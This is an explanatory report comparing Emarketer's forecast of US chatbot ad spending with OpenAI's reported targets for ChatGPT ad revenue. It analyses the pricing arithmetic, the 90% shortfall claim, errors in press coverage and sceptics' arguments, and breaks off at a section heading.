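# Emarketer's forecast for chatbot advertising and OpenAI's ChatGPT ad revenue targets

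## How ChatGPT ads work and what OpenAI told investors to expect

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has carried ads since February 9, 2026. Most users pay nothing, and ads are one way for OpenAI to earn money from them. Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) reports that the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. Emarketer, a US market research firm that forecasts ad spending and media use, expects all standalone chatbots together to earn only $5.41 billion from US ads in 2030, as Fast Company's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check* reported in July. Standalone chatbots are those used in their own app or site, not as part of a search results page. Much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Emarketer depends on a few trade terms and on where OpenAI's figures came from.

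### How an online ad business earns money

An online service's ad revenue is the number of people who can see ads, times the number of ads each person sees, times the price per ad. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. Ad load is the number of ads a service shows for a given amount of use, such as per hour or per hundred replies. The oldest way to price ads is by CPM ("cost per mille"), the amount an advertiser pays for a thousand impressions.

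Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who can see ads, and each receives 100 replies a month, 20 of which carry an ad. That makes 200 million impressions a month. At $30 per thousand impressions, advertisers pay $6 million.

Other pricing models could bring in the same $6 million. Under cost-per-click pricing, the advertiser pays only when someone clicks. If one impression in 200 leads to a click, the ads get a million clicks, which bring in $6 million at $6 each. Under cost-per-action pricing, the advertiser pays only when someone buys or signs up. If one click in 20 leads to a purchase, the 50,000 purchases bring in $6 million at $120 each.

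The pricing schemes differ in who bears the risk. An advertiser who buys by CPM pays even for ads that everybody ignores, whereas with pricing by the click, the chatbot's owner earns nothing unless it finds people who respond. Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* emphasizes that CPM pricing suits advertisers who want to reach many people, while pricing by result is how Google and Meta came to earn so much from each user. Revenue per user is the product of the second and third quantities, ads seen and price per ad, which comes to 60 cents a month in the example.

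The last term is the annualized run rate, which is revenue over a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. A chatbot that earned $6 million last month has a run rate of $72 million, even if that was its first month of business. OpenAI reports its progress in run rates. In late March a spokesperson said the ad pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of its launch. That is a little over $8 million a month, as cafetechinenglish notes in *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*. PPC Land (2026) converts it to about $11.5 million earned over the six weeks, which is probably an upper limit because it assumes the pilot sold ads at its final pace from the first day. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* mistakenly described the $100 million as money already earned after six weeks, which is almost nine times PPC Land's figure.

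### From "last resort" to launch

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I hate ads" at a Harvard event in 2024 and called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). He argued that ads set a company's interests against its users' and called them a last resort as a business model. Tubefilter dates the event to October, but Harvard Magazine (2024) places Altman's talk at the university on May 1, which is more likely right.

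Altman's position on ads softened before the launch. Search Engine Land reported that he praised Instagram's ads and said there was "probably" some ad product that would be a net gain for users, though he didn't know what it was. When the plan came out in January 2026, he explained that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it, according to Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*. The Information, a technology news site, reported that month that the vast majority of ChatGPT's nearly 900 million weekly users had no paid subscription.

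OpenAI announced its plan for ChatGPT ads on January 16 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would appear in the Free tier and in Go, the cheapest subscription, at $8 a month in the United States. They would be at the bottom of an answer, labeled and visibly separated from it, and would appear only when OpenAI had a relevant product to show. The company promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The last promise limits ad revenue, because users who spend more time in ChatGPT can be shown more ads.

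The test began in the United States on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system chose ads by matching those advertisers had submitted with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit or a grocery delivery service. Advertisers received totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but never the chats.

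Several launch rules limited how many people could see ads or how many ads they could see. The more expensive tiers (Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education) had no ads. OpenAI didn't show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted were under 18, or place ads near the topics of health, mental health or politics. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. Mobile Dev Memo estimated that roughly 85% of US Free and Go users were eligible for ads in April, and that roughly 15% of all ChatGPT users were in the US. With 920 million weekly users in total, the pilot could reach at most 117 million people.

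At first, OpenAI sold ChatGPT ads to large companies. It asked pilot brands to spend at least $200,000, according to an Adweek report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026). It charged only by impression, at $60 per thousand impressions, but that price soon fell. By late March, more than 600 advertisers had joined.

On May 5 OpenAI opened Ads Manager, a self-serve tool that lets US businesses set a budget, upload an ad and start a campaign online without a salesperson. OpenAI had already cut the minimum spend to $50,000, and Axios reported that it had now dropped the minimum entirely. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) also introduced cost-per-click bidding and described two measurement tools, a tracking pixel and a data connection called the Conversions API. These show advertisers whether people who responded to an ad went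 on to buy something, which advertisers need to know to price ads by their results. Within about a month OpenAI had added targeting by ZIP code and custom audience, and had let selected advertisers bid by cost per action, according to PPC Land's (2026) June account of Emarketer's forecast.

On March 26 OpenAI said it would also pilot ads in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and on May 7 it added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. PPC Land dates the British launch to June 6, and OpenAI confirmed on August 11 that ads were running in all five countries named in May. When the dispute over the targets reached the general press in July 2026, ChatGPT ads were five months old, and for most of that time they had been an American product that was expensive for advertisers to start using.

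### The targets

On the day of the January announcement, before the first ad ran, the *Financial Times* cited a person close to OpenAI who said the company expected "low billions" of dollars from ads in 2026, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026).

Axios published the year-by-year series on April 9, attributing it to a source familiar with recent presentations to investors. OpenAI had not announced the figures, and Sophia reported for Reuters that the company did not immediately respond to the agency's questions about them. The Information published nearly the same series that day, with its columnist Martin Peers giving $2.4 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030. The two outlets' numbers are so close that OpenAI very likely did present them, and the small differences look like rounding or successive versions of one document.

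A research note that the bank Barclays published on April 14 very likely repeats OpenAI's own projections, perhaps with some detail added by the bank, so it should not be counted as a second, independent forecast. The note, whose table Emarketer reproduced, also has ChatGPT ads earning $2.4 billion in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030. PPC Land treats these figures as Barclays' own projection, but The Information's *OpenAI’s $102B Advertising Forecast, Nebius’ AI Acquisition Talks, Meta’s New AI Model* (2026) had called the $102 billion an internal OpenAI projection five days before the note. On April 10, Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030*, attributed to OpenAI the same revenue per user for 2026, 2027 and 2030 that Barclays later published.

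The Barclays table is still useful, because it shows what each year's target requires from each user who can see ads.

| Year | Ad revenue target (Axios) | Multiple of the year before | Revenue per user who can see ads (Barclays, from PPC Land) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | $3.50 |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 | $12 |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 | $20 |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 | $35 |
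| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 | $60 |

Reuters put Google's 2025 ad revenue at $294.69 billion and Meta's at $196.18 billion, so OpenAI's 2030 target is about a third of Google's figure and half of Meta's. The five targets in the table add up to $191.5 billion from ads alone, much more than OpenAI had projected before. The Information reported in January that the company expected a total of $110 billion through 2030 from nonpaying users, presumably including shopping revenue as well as ads.

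Axios also reported the main assumption behind the series, that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. That is three times the 920 million in April 2026 and would require growth of about 30% a year for four years. ChatGPT missed an earlier target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By the end of August 2026 it had more than one billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

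Most of the projected revenue growth would have to come from earning more per user. Barclays projects that the number of people who can see ads will rise from 0.7 billion in 2026 to 1.7 billion in 2030, a factor of 2.4, while revenue per user rises by a factor of 17. The bank assumes that use stays constant at four queries per user per day, so the increase in revenue per user has to come entirely from earning more on each query, from $0.002 in 2026 to $0.041 in 2030. To achieve that, OpenAI would have to show more ads per reply, charge more for each ad, or both.

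Mobile Dev Memo correctly treats the $60 as a worldwide average, but it cannot be an average over all 2.75 billion weekly users, because that would produce $165 billion, well above the $100 billion target. Multiplying $60 by the 1.7 billion users who can see ads gives $102 billion. Averaged over all weekly users, including paying subscribers, the target is about $36 per user.

The first target, for 2026, was also steep. If the pilot had earned no more than $11.5 million by late March, OpenAI needed nearly $2.5 billion from the remaining nine months of the year. That is about $270 million a month on average, when it was taking in $8 million a month. Peers thought the 2026 figure ambitious and the later ones more so, and suggested that OpenAI stop giving investors forecasts that run to 2030. Cafetechinenglish links the targets to a possible stock market listing and interprets them as a way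 to convince investors that free users can bring in enough revenue to cover their costs, which is a reason to treat the later targets as a statement of ambition. Nobody had reported a revision by August 31, when Axios (2026) repeated both the $2.5 billion and the $100 billion figures.

### Whether the 2026 figure is worldwide

Accounts differ on whether the $2.5 billion is global or US-only revenue, which affects what it can fairly be compared with. PPC Land's June article states that Reuters, citing Axios, had reported "$2.5 billion in US ad revenue". Neither the Reuters text nor the Axios report it relied on limits the figure to the United States. PPC Land's earlier article, on the Barclays note, describes the projections as covering ChatGPT's global advertising business.

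The arithmetic strongly suggests that OpenAI's $2.5 billion target was worldwide rather than US-only, though only the investor documents could confirm it. At $3.50 per user, reaching roughly $2.5 billion takes about 700 million users, or about twice the population of the United States. Mobile Dev Memo's rough estimate in April also supports a worldwide target. It found that showing ads to every free user worldwide, on terms like the pilot's, would bring in just over $1 billion a year. A US-only target of $2.5 billion would have required more than double that from about 15% of the users.

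The 2026 figure is therefore almost certainly worldwide, and so is the $100 billion for 2030, which belongs to the same series. Neither Axios nor Reuters reported how much of either sum OpenAI expects to earn in the United States.

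## What Emarketer forecast, and what the 90% figure compares

Emarketer's forecast covers only US advertising, while OpenAI's targets are worldwide, so comparing them requires a guess at how much of the targeted revenue would come from the US. Nate Elliott, the Emarketer analyst who wrote the forecast, put the US share at about half. The claim that ChatGPT will fall 90% short of its target very probably relies on that guess.

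### Three kinds of AI advertising

Elliott's report, *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026*, came out on June 4. It forecasts that US spending on AI advertising will grow about 21% a year, from $32.03 billion in 2026 to $68.25 billion in 2030. Emarketer divides this spending into three categories by where an ad appears.

The largest category is search-adjacent advertising, which appears on search results pages that also have an AI-written summary, such as Google's AI Overviews. Emarketer's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers* describes these ads as traditional Google paid listings that happen to appear next to AI content. Conversational search advertising appears inside a search engine's chat mode, such as Google's AI Mode. Chatbot advertising, the smallest category, appears in standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT. Elliott had presented the main numbers at an Emarketer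 event in May.

| Category | 2026 | Share of 2026 total | 2030 | Share of 2030 total | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-adjacent | $26.42 billion | 82.5% | about $39.6 billion | 58% | 1.5 |
| Conversational search | about $4.65 billion | 14.5% | about $23.3 billion | 34% | 5.0 |
| Standalone chatbots | $0.96 billion | 3% | $5.41 billion | 8% | 5.6 |
| Total | $32.03 billion | 100% | $68.25 billion | 100% | 2.1 |

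Emarketer's *AI advertising booms as audiences and spending shift away from traditional search* gives the exact 2026 amounts for search-adjacent and chatbot ads, and Elliott's talk gives the 2030 shares for both. The conversational search figures and the 2030 amount for search-adjacent ads follow from these by multiplication and subtraction.

Elliott expects conversational search ads to scale faster than chatbot ads. That is true in dollars, since conversational search ads gain about $18.6 billion by 2030 and chatbot ads only $4.5 billion. In percentage terms, chatbot ads grow slightly faster because they start from almost nothing.

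Emarketer forecasts that chatbot ad spending will rise by 1,641.1% in 2026, which implies about $55 million in 2025. None of the 2025 money can have come from ChatGPT, which carried no ads until February 2026. Emarketer's *FAQ on ChatGPT Advertising* (2026) mistakenly dates their start to late 2025. The money presumably came from products such as Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which Emarketer also counts as chatbots. Emarketer expects chatbot ad spending to grow by an average of 54% a year from 2026 to 2030, which would be very fast in most industries but is far too slow for OpenAI's target.

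### What Emarketer counts and leaves out

According to the notes to its data, Emarketer (2026) includes ordinary search ads in the total only when the results page has AI-generated content. Suppose a shoe store buys a Google ad for people who search for "running shoes". Emarketer counts the store's spending as AI advertising if Google puts an AI Overview on the results page and leaves it out otherwise, though the ad, the advertiser and the price may be the same.

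As PPC Land points out, this rule keeps much of Google's search business out of the total. But it also lets the total grow when Google shows AI Overviews on more pages, even if advertisers spend no more. The $68.25 billion is therefore an estimate of how much advertising will appear in or near AI content, and a poor guide to how much new money AI will bring in.

The chatbot category doesn't have this problem, because every ad in it appears inside a chatbot. Emarketer lists ads priced by click, engagement or impression, but not cost-per-action ads, which OpenAI had begun to offer. The list probably isn't meant to be complete, but if Emarketer did exclude cost-per-action ads, its chatbot figure would increasingly understate OpenAI's revenue as advertisers moved to them.

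Fast Company and Goodwin's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target* both list Google's AI Mode as a standalone chatbot, alongside ChatGPT, Copilot and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping (the new name for Rufus). Emarketer instead names AI Mode and Bing Copilot Search in its definition of conversational search ads, and names neither in its definition of chatbot ads. Elliott's summary of the report also gives AI Mode as the example of conversational search, and ChatGPT and Gemini as the examples of standalone chatbots. Fast Company and Goodwin name the same four products in the same order, so they probably copied the mistake from a common source.

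The classification matters because Emarketer expects conversational search to be more than four times the size of the chatbot category in 2030. If the $5.41 billion chatbot forecast included AI Mode, it would leave much less room for ChatGPT. The difference between the two categories is also small, and Elliott describes AI Mode as a chatbot based in a search engine. Emarketer expects US advertisers to spend about $28.7 billion across both categories in 2030, which is all the spending it forecasts inside AI conversations. If people used ChatGPT for the searches that Emarketer expects them to do in AI Mode, some of the conversational search money could go to OpenAI.

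Besides its main forecast, Emarketer has a "high chatbot cannibalization scenario" for a shift of this kind, in which chatbot ads take a significant part of the spending from both kinds of search advertising. One example it gives of a format that could do this is ads in Google's Gemini, which it expects to start in 2027. Google would then be taking money from its own search ads, so OpenAI would have to share the gains even in this scenario. The $5.41 billion reported in the press is presumably from the main forecast.

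### The earlier forecast of 13.6%

In an older forecast, from June 2025, Emarketer expected US spending on AI search ads to rise from just over $1 billion that year to nearly $26 billion in 2029, when it would make up 13.6% of all search ad spending, according to Pakistan Today's *AI-driven search ad spending in US to reach $26 billion by 2029* (2025). Axios still cited the 13.6% figure in May 2026, when OpenAI opened its self-serve tool.

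The new total and the older series use different definitions. The January 2026 version of the older series, Emarketer's *AI Search Ad Spending* (2026), counted ads within chatbots and AI summaries but excluded all standard paid search listings. The new total includes those listings whenever AI content appears on the same page.

With this change, Emarketer now forecasts that search-adjacent ads will grow by 152% in 2026 to $26.42 billion. That implies about $10.5 billion in 2025, roughly ten times what the older forecast gave for all AI search ads that year. By coincidence, the new figure for 2026 is close to the older figure for 2029, so a reader who compared the two might wrongly conclude that the market had reached that size three years early.

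A fairer comparison is between the older $26 billion and the $28.7 billion that Emarketer now expects for ads inside AI conversations in 2030, though the older series also included ads embedded in AI summaries. On this comparison, Emarketer has become somewhat more cautious, since it now expects a similar sum a year later. The new forecast also separates search engines from chatbots, which the published figures from 2025 did not, and allocates about four fifths of the money to search engines.

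### Where "90%" comes from

In a June 9 LinkedIn post that PPC Land quotes, Elliott wrote that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to collect about $50 billion from US ads in 2030, and that Emarketer thought the entire addressable market would be "1/10th that". The reported targets don't include a US share, so the $50 billion is most likely Elliott's own estimate, half of the $100 billion target.

Emarketer's forecast of $5.41 billion is about a tenth of $50 billion (10.8%), a shortfall of 89%. It is 5.4% of the full $100 billion, a shortfall of almost 95%. Someone may have rounded 95% down to 90%, but Elliott's post makes it more likely that the 90% figure came from the comparison with $50 billion.

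On July 13, the trade magazine Adweek (2026) ran an article whose headline had OpenAI's ad business "on Pace to Miss Its Own Forecast By 90%". The summary below the headline left out the $50 billion figure and didn't mention the United States. It compared OpenAI's $100 billion with Emarketer's $5.41 billion, which gives a shortfall of about 95% rather than the 90% in the headline.

On July 17, Emarketer published its own article, *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI’s 2030 target*. It estimated that OpenAI's US revenues would fall roughly 90% short of the $100 billion. It acknowledged that its figure covered only the US, but noted that the US is OpenAI's largest market. Taken literally, this compares US revenue with a worldwide target, and the shortfall should again be about 95%. Noting that the US is the largest market doesn't make the comparison valid, because the largest market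 could account for 20% of revenue or 60%.

The general press took up the story over the following days. Emarketer continued to compare the two numbers but did not always include the US label. In a podcast on July 24, *What If the EU Bans Infinite Scroll, Facebook Becomes Cool*, Elliott said that US marketers would spend $68 billion on AI advertising in 2030, but described the $5.4 billion simply as the total market for ads in chatbots. Emarketer's *Highly unlikely predictions* (2026) repeated that description on August 17.

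### How much the US share matters

OpenAI's $100 billion target is worldwide and Emarketer's $5.41 billion forecast is not, so comparing them exaggerates the shortfall. But the forecast includes ChatGPT's competitors, while the target is for ChatGPT alone, which makes the shortfall look smaller.

The second effect is small. Emarketer cites a sales presentation by the ad technology firm Criteo that puts ChatGPT's share of AI assistant traffic at 70%. If ChatGPT earned the same share of US chatbot ad revenue in 2030, it would receive about $3.8 billion. That is 92% below Elliott's $50 billion, compared with 89% for the forecast covering all chatbots.

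The US share of the target matters more. The table shows the shortfall for several possible shares, on the generous assumption that ChatGPT earns all of the $5.41 billion.

| US share of the $100 billion | US target | Emarketer's $5.41 billion as a share of it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $15 billion | 36% | 64% |
| 30% | $30 billion | 18% | 82% |
| 50% (Elliott's figure) | $50 billion | 11% | 89% |
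| 70% | $70 billion | 8% | 92% |
| 100% | $100 billion | 5% | 95% |

The 15% in the first row is Mobile Dev Memo's estimate of the US share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI probably expects the US share of revenue to be well above that, because advertisers generally pay more to reach Americans than people in most other countries. Elliott's 50% is uncertain, but even with the lowest share in the table, Emarketer's forecast for US chatbot ad revenue is little more than a third of the US revenue OpenAI's target requires.

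Both forecasts could come true only if ChatGPT earned at least $94.6 billion outside the United States, more than 17 times its US revenue. That is very unlikely, because the United States is OpenAI's largest market. OpenAI and Emarketer therefore disagree by a large margin about the American market.

Emarketer made no global forecast, as Fast Company noted, so the comparison cannot establish a worldwide shortfall. If ChatGPT's ad revenue fell short abroad by the same proportion as Emarketer expects in the United States, it would total roughly $11 billion, about 90% below OpenAI's $100 billion target. But this requires a second assumption, about countries where ChatGPT ads had barely begun when Emarketer made its forecast in May.

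Adweek's summary also misleadingly called the $5.41 billion a ceiling. The figure is what Emarketer expects advertisers to spend, and they could spend more. The description may have come from Elliott's phrase "addressable market", which usually means the most that sellers could earn from a market.

ChatGPT is by far the largest chatbot, so a forecast for the category is mostly a forecast for ChatGPT. If OpenAI sold more ads than Emarketer expects, the market would be larger too. PPC Land and a Taiwanese report, 方's *OpenAI 千億美元營收目標恐難達成* (2026), both point out that OpenAI would miss its target even if it won the whole chatbot ad market, but this adds little. The argument that OpenAI will fall short has to rest on Emarketer's reasons for expecting few ads at low prices.

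The phrase "on pace to miss" has a similar weakness, because it suggests that someone had measured OpenAI's progress toward the target. Fast Company likewise described the forecast as a report on "the early numbers". The 90% figure is a prediction about 2030 that Emarketer made when ChatGPT ads were about three months old. Emarketer uses companies' reported revenues in its forecasts, but in May OpenAI had disclosed little more than a run rate of $100 million.

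### Errors in the July coverage

TechSpot made the most serious errors, getting the year and the region wrong. On July 21 it reported that OpenAI's ad revenue could fall 90% short of its 2026 target, and described the $5.41 billion as the worldwide potential of the whole AI industry. A later copy of the article corrects both.

The newsletter Acceler8 also applied the shortfall to the wrong year, saying that OpenAI was on pace for roughly 10% of its "year-one forecast". It credited this to an analyst at Adweek and then cited Emarketer's $5.41 billion as a separate finding, which made one forecast look like two independent ones that agreed.

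Wilkins (2026), in Futurism's *OpenAI Appears to Be Missing Its Sales Goals by a Vast Margin*, didn't mention that the forecast covers only the US and called the 2026 chatbot market a "six-figure" one. Emarketer's figure is $0.96 billion, which has nine figures, so the description is too small by a factor of about a thousand. The Taiwanese report kept the US label and said OpenAI's target is nearly 20 times the size of the chatbot market. The arithmetic is correct (the ratio is 18.5), but it still divides a worldwide number by a US one.

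Emarketer's forecast is consistent with a 90% shortfall in 2026 only if ChatGPT earns about a quarter or less of US chatbot ad revenue. Falling 90% short of its $2.5 billion target would leave OpenAI with $250 million, about a quarter of what Emarketer expects US chatbots to earn from ads that year. If any of the $250 million came from abroad, ChatGPT's US share would be smaller still.

Emarketer's forecast and OpenAI's target are much closer for 2026 than for 2030. If half of OpenAI's 2026 target is American, the US part is $1.25 billion, and Emarketer's forecast of $0.96 billion for all chatbots is 23% below it. The US share is probably higher in the first year, because the ads started in the United States. If the entire $2.5 billion were American, Emarketer's forecast would be 62% below it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about growth after 2026. Emarketer expects US chatbot advertising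 to grow to five to six times its 2026 size by 2030, while OpenAI is targeting ChatGPT ad revenue of 40 times its 2026 level.

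## Why Emarketer and other sceptics think the targets are out of reach

Emarketer has doubts about growth after 2026 because it sees limits on how many ads a chatbot can show, how much advertisers will pay for each one, and how much of people's AI use will happen in chatbots. These factors multiply, so moderate shortfalls in each would produce a large shortfall in revenue. If all three were half of what OpenAI planned, its ad revenue would be an eighth of the target.

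### How many ads fit, and at what price

A search results page has room for several paid listings, whereas ChatGPT launched with a single ad below the answer. According to PPC Land, Elliott concluded that chatbots would have to put an ad in nearly every commercial reply to earn the $5.41 billion Emarketer forecasts. Commercial replies are those to people who might be about to buy something, such as a person comparing running shoes. If Elliott is right, OpenAI can't earn ten times as much just by putting ads in more of these replies. It would have to put several ads in each reply, advertise in conversations that have nothing to do with shopping, or charge far more per ad. In Emarketer's May 1 podcast, *AI Assistants That Sell You Things On The Side*, Elliott predicted that a company trying for $100 billion would soon be putting ads in every turn of a conversation.

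Emarketer expects OpenAI's price per thousand ad impressions (CPM) to fall from $60 at launch to about $15 by 2030. In Emarketer's *ChatGPT With a Side of Ads* (2026), Elliott argues that buyers will pay only what an ad is worth to them, whatever price the seller quotes. He compared $60 to the rate for a Super Bowl commercial, and told an Emarketer event that a corner deli, which doesn't advertise during the Super Bowl, won't pay that much to advertise in ChatGPT either. OpenAI has to accept prices that small businesses can afford, because a few hundred large brands can't supply $100 billion.

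Localogy's *Did OpenAI Overestimate its Ad Revenue Potential?* (2026) adds a reason that applies to any new ad format. ChatGPT adds to the ad space for sale, but the number of advertisers and their budgets stay relatively fixed. When advertisers spread roughly the same money over more ads, the price of each ad tends to fall.

The price had already dropped to $25 by mid-April, which PPC Land takes as a sign that the decline is under way. This is weak evidence about 2030, since OpenAI set the $60 price itself before any market existed. Elliott conceded in February that a high CPM might be justifiable if ChatGPT ads worked like brand advertising, which companies buy to become known rather than to get an immediate sale. His objection was that OpenAI gave advertisers almost no way to measure whether the ads worked. OpenAI has since added measurement tools, which weakens that objection but not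 the argument about supply.

At Emarketer's price of $15 per thousand impressions, its $5.41 billion forecast works out to about 361 billion impressions a year. Emarketer counts 152.9 million users of generative AI in the United States in 2026, so each of them would see six or seven chatbot ads a day. If half of OpenAI's $100 billion target came from the United States, as Elliott assumes, each user would have to see about 60 a day. If the US share were only 15%, each would have to see about 18, but OpenAI would then need $85 billion from countries where ads generally sell for less. There will be more users by 2030, which lowers all of these per-user figures in the same proportion.

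Emarketer's forecast is low mainly because the company expects each ad to be cheap. It is not especially pessimistic about volume, since the estimated six or seven ads a day is a lot for a service that began 2026 with none.

### Where people use AI, and what they use it for

Elliott gives the most weight to Google because he expects most consumer use of AI to take place on its search engine and the AI tools attached to it. That would leave standalone chatbots with a minority of the places where an ad could appear. At the May event he argued that chatbots have not taken people away from search. Over three and a half years in which AI use soared, more people searched on Google and they spent more time there each day. Regular AI users were also more likely than average to tell Emarketer that they search on Google several times a day.

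The survey finding is less informative than it sounds, because people who spend a lot of time online probably use both chatbots and search engines more than others do, and they might have searched even more if ChatGPT didn't exist. The growth in Google's overall use is better evidence, because it would be hard to explain if chatbots were replacing search on a large scale. But people could still be asking ChatGPT the questions that are worth the most to advertisers.

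Google also has an easier way to start selling ads in AI products. Nearly every advertiser already buys Google's search listings, so Google can place them in or beside an AI answer and, as Elliott put it in February, make a ton of money right away. OpenAI had to recruit its advertisers and build its buying tools from nothing. This argument is strong for the next year or two but weaker for 2030, because OpenAI will have had four years to catch up by then.

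People often use ChatGPT for tasks that don't suggest they want to buy anything, such as fixing code or drafting an email. Elliott wrote on LinkedIn that search made money because its users "were already in commercial retrieval mode", meaning that they were looking for something to buy. Grace Harmon, another Emarketer analyst, said on the May podcast that many people ask chatbots for medical advice, and that a sponsored result there would interrupt the conversation and break the user's trust. OpenAI's rules already keep ads away from health topics.

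Elliott's remarks on this are not entirely consistent. In February he observed that chatbots increasingly mention products even when answering questions with no commercial purpose, such as why a person's back hurts, and suggested that this makes them a good place for brand advertising. If so, useful ads could appear in more conversations than just those in which somebody is shopping. Brand ads would still have to sell at a high price to make up the difference, and Emarketer expects the price to fall.

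Users' dislike of ads plays only a small part in Elliott's case. In an Ipsos survey that Emarketer cites, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less. But in a Forrester survey, 83% of online adults said they would keep using free AI services that introduced ads. Elliott thinks people complain about ads in every new medium and then accept them when the alternative is to pay, so he doesn't predict that ads will drive large numbers of users away from ChatGPT.

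### Three conditions at once

According to Goodwin's summary of a July Adweek article, to reach $100 billion OpenAI would have to win a large part of what advertisers now spend on search, become the dominant seller in a mature chatbot ad market, and offer ads that work better than any earlier format. Elliott had said in May that the industry's most optimistic forecasts would require AI to replace search entirely and its ads to be the most effective ever created. He said neither was happening.

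Either condition could hold without the other. Advertisers could move a large part of their search budgets into chatbots but spend most of it with Google, or OpenAI could dominate a chatbot ad market that stayed small. According to TechSpot, advertisers would first have to abandon search engines and social media, and OpenAI would then have to beat its rivals for the money.

If OpenAI needs all three, its chance of success can't be higher than its chance of meeting the hardest one, and is very likely lower. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ChatGPT ads have a 20% chance of outperforming every earlier format. Outperforming them would give advertisers a good reason to move their search budgets, so assume an 80% chance that they would. If OpenAI then has a 50% chance of dominating the resulting market, the chance of all three is 20% × 80% × 50%, or 8%.

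The 80% matters because success on one condition makes success on the others more likely. Someone who gave advertisers only a 30% chance of moving their budgets and treated the three conditions as unrelated would get 3%, which overstates the sceptics' case. Elliott's list on the May podcast was longer and included more people using AI, a larger share of them choosing ChatGPT, longer conversations, enough users on the tiers with ads, and a launch in about 200 countries, when OpenAI was in only one. Several of these would also tend to succeed or fail together.

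These conditions are somewhat stricter than the target requires. OpenAI could reach $100 billion without AI replacing search entirely, and without its ads earning as much as Google's or Meta's already do. Localogy puts worldwide search advertising at about $290 billion, so OpenAI would need about a third of that, or less if some of its revenue came from social media budgets or new spending.

The third condition is more convincing as a claim about speed. Localogy calls the growth rate "highly questionable" and calculates it as 110% a year, but it counts five years of growth between 2026 and 2030. There are only four, so the rate is about 150%. The ad company WPP Media calls generative AI search advertising the fastest-growing ad format in history, yet projects only $100 billion from it worldwide by 2030, according to Axios. OpenAI would need to earn as much as WPP Media projects for all sellers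 combined, including Google.

### Earlier ad businesses

Some sceptics point to how long other companies took to build an ad business. On the day OpenAI announced its ads, Martin Peers of The Information cited Netflix, which introduced ads on one of its tiers in late 2022. Netflix's US ad revenue was projected at only $3.26 billion for 2026, its fourth year of selling ads, while Meta had taken in $50 billion from ads in a single quarter. Elliott compares OpenAI with Google, which by his count took two decades to reach the revenue OpenAI wants in under five years. Fast Company notes that Meta has been building its ad business since 2007.

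OpenAI's target for 2029, its fourth year of selling ads, is $53 billion. If half of that comes from the US, as Elliott assumes, the US portion would be about eight times what Netflix was projected to earn at the same stage. Netflix is also a precedent for falling ad prices. Marcus Johnson, host of Emarketer's podcast, recalled that it started with very high rates and had to bring them down closer to the market.

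Netflix is an imperfect guide because it sells television ads to viewers who are already paying, and it can't let a small business bid for a click at the moment someone asks about its product. Google and Meta are closer to what OpenAI wants to become, but both began when far fewer people were online and advertisers had to learn a new way of buying. OpenAI's ad business started with nearly 900 million weekly users and an industry that already knew how to buy ads by auction. These cases are good evidence that ad businesses usually take longer than four years to become very large, but weaker evidence of how much longer OpenAI's will take. The Netflix projection also comes from Emarketer, so it isn't a fully independent reason to doubt the targets.

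### Guesses and ulterior motives

Other criticism concerns the forecasting. In February, before the ad targets became public, the analyst Jim Chanos, a well-known sceptic, suggested that OpenAI's projections were maybe "just guesses". The Information repeated the remark in April, alongside Peers's objection to forecasts that run to 2030.

Elliott went further in the LinkedIn discussion of his report, where he attributed the high forecasts for chatbot revenue to "lazy forecasting, and obvious ulterior motives". OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate. When it announced ads in January, it was trying to raise as much as $100 billion from investors, and a large new source of revenue helps to justify the price they pay. That is a good reason to discount OpenAI's figures as evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

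Emarketer has commercial interests too. It sells its forecasts to clients, including advertisers, and keeps the full AI advertising report for paying subscribers. The report's subtitle, which includes the phrase "Falls Far Short of Its $100 Billion Target", is likely to attract attention. Emarketer's clients presumably want accurate numbers, so it has less reason than OpenAI to skew its forecasts in one direction. But it also advises marketers to treat ChatGPT ads as a structured test and not as a core channel. If enough of them follow that advice, they will spend less on ChatGPT and help make the forecast come true.

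Peers's objection also applies to Emarketer's forecast, because the 2030 figure depends on a price four years ahead in a market that barely existed when Emarketer made the estimate.

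## Why OpenAI and some analysts think ChatGPT can become a very large ad business

The optimists disagree with Emarketer mainly about how much an ad in a chatbot is worth. Emarketer expects the price to fall as ChatGPT shows more ads. OpenAI thinks its ads can become much more valuable because people tell ChatGPT in detail what they want. Some outside analysts also expect a large business. Published figures for 2030 range from about $20 billion to more than $100 billion, although several of the highest are very probably OpenAI's own forecast attributed to other sources.

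### What people tell a chatbot

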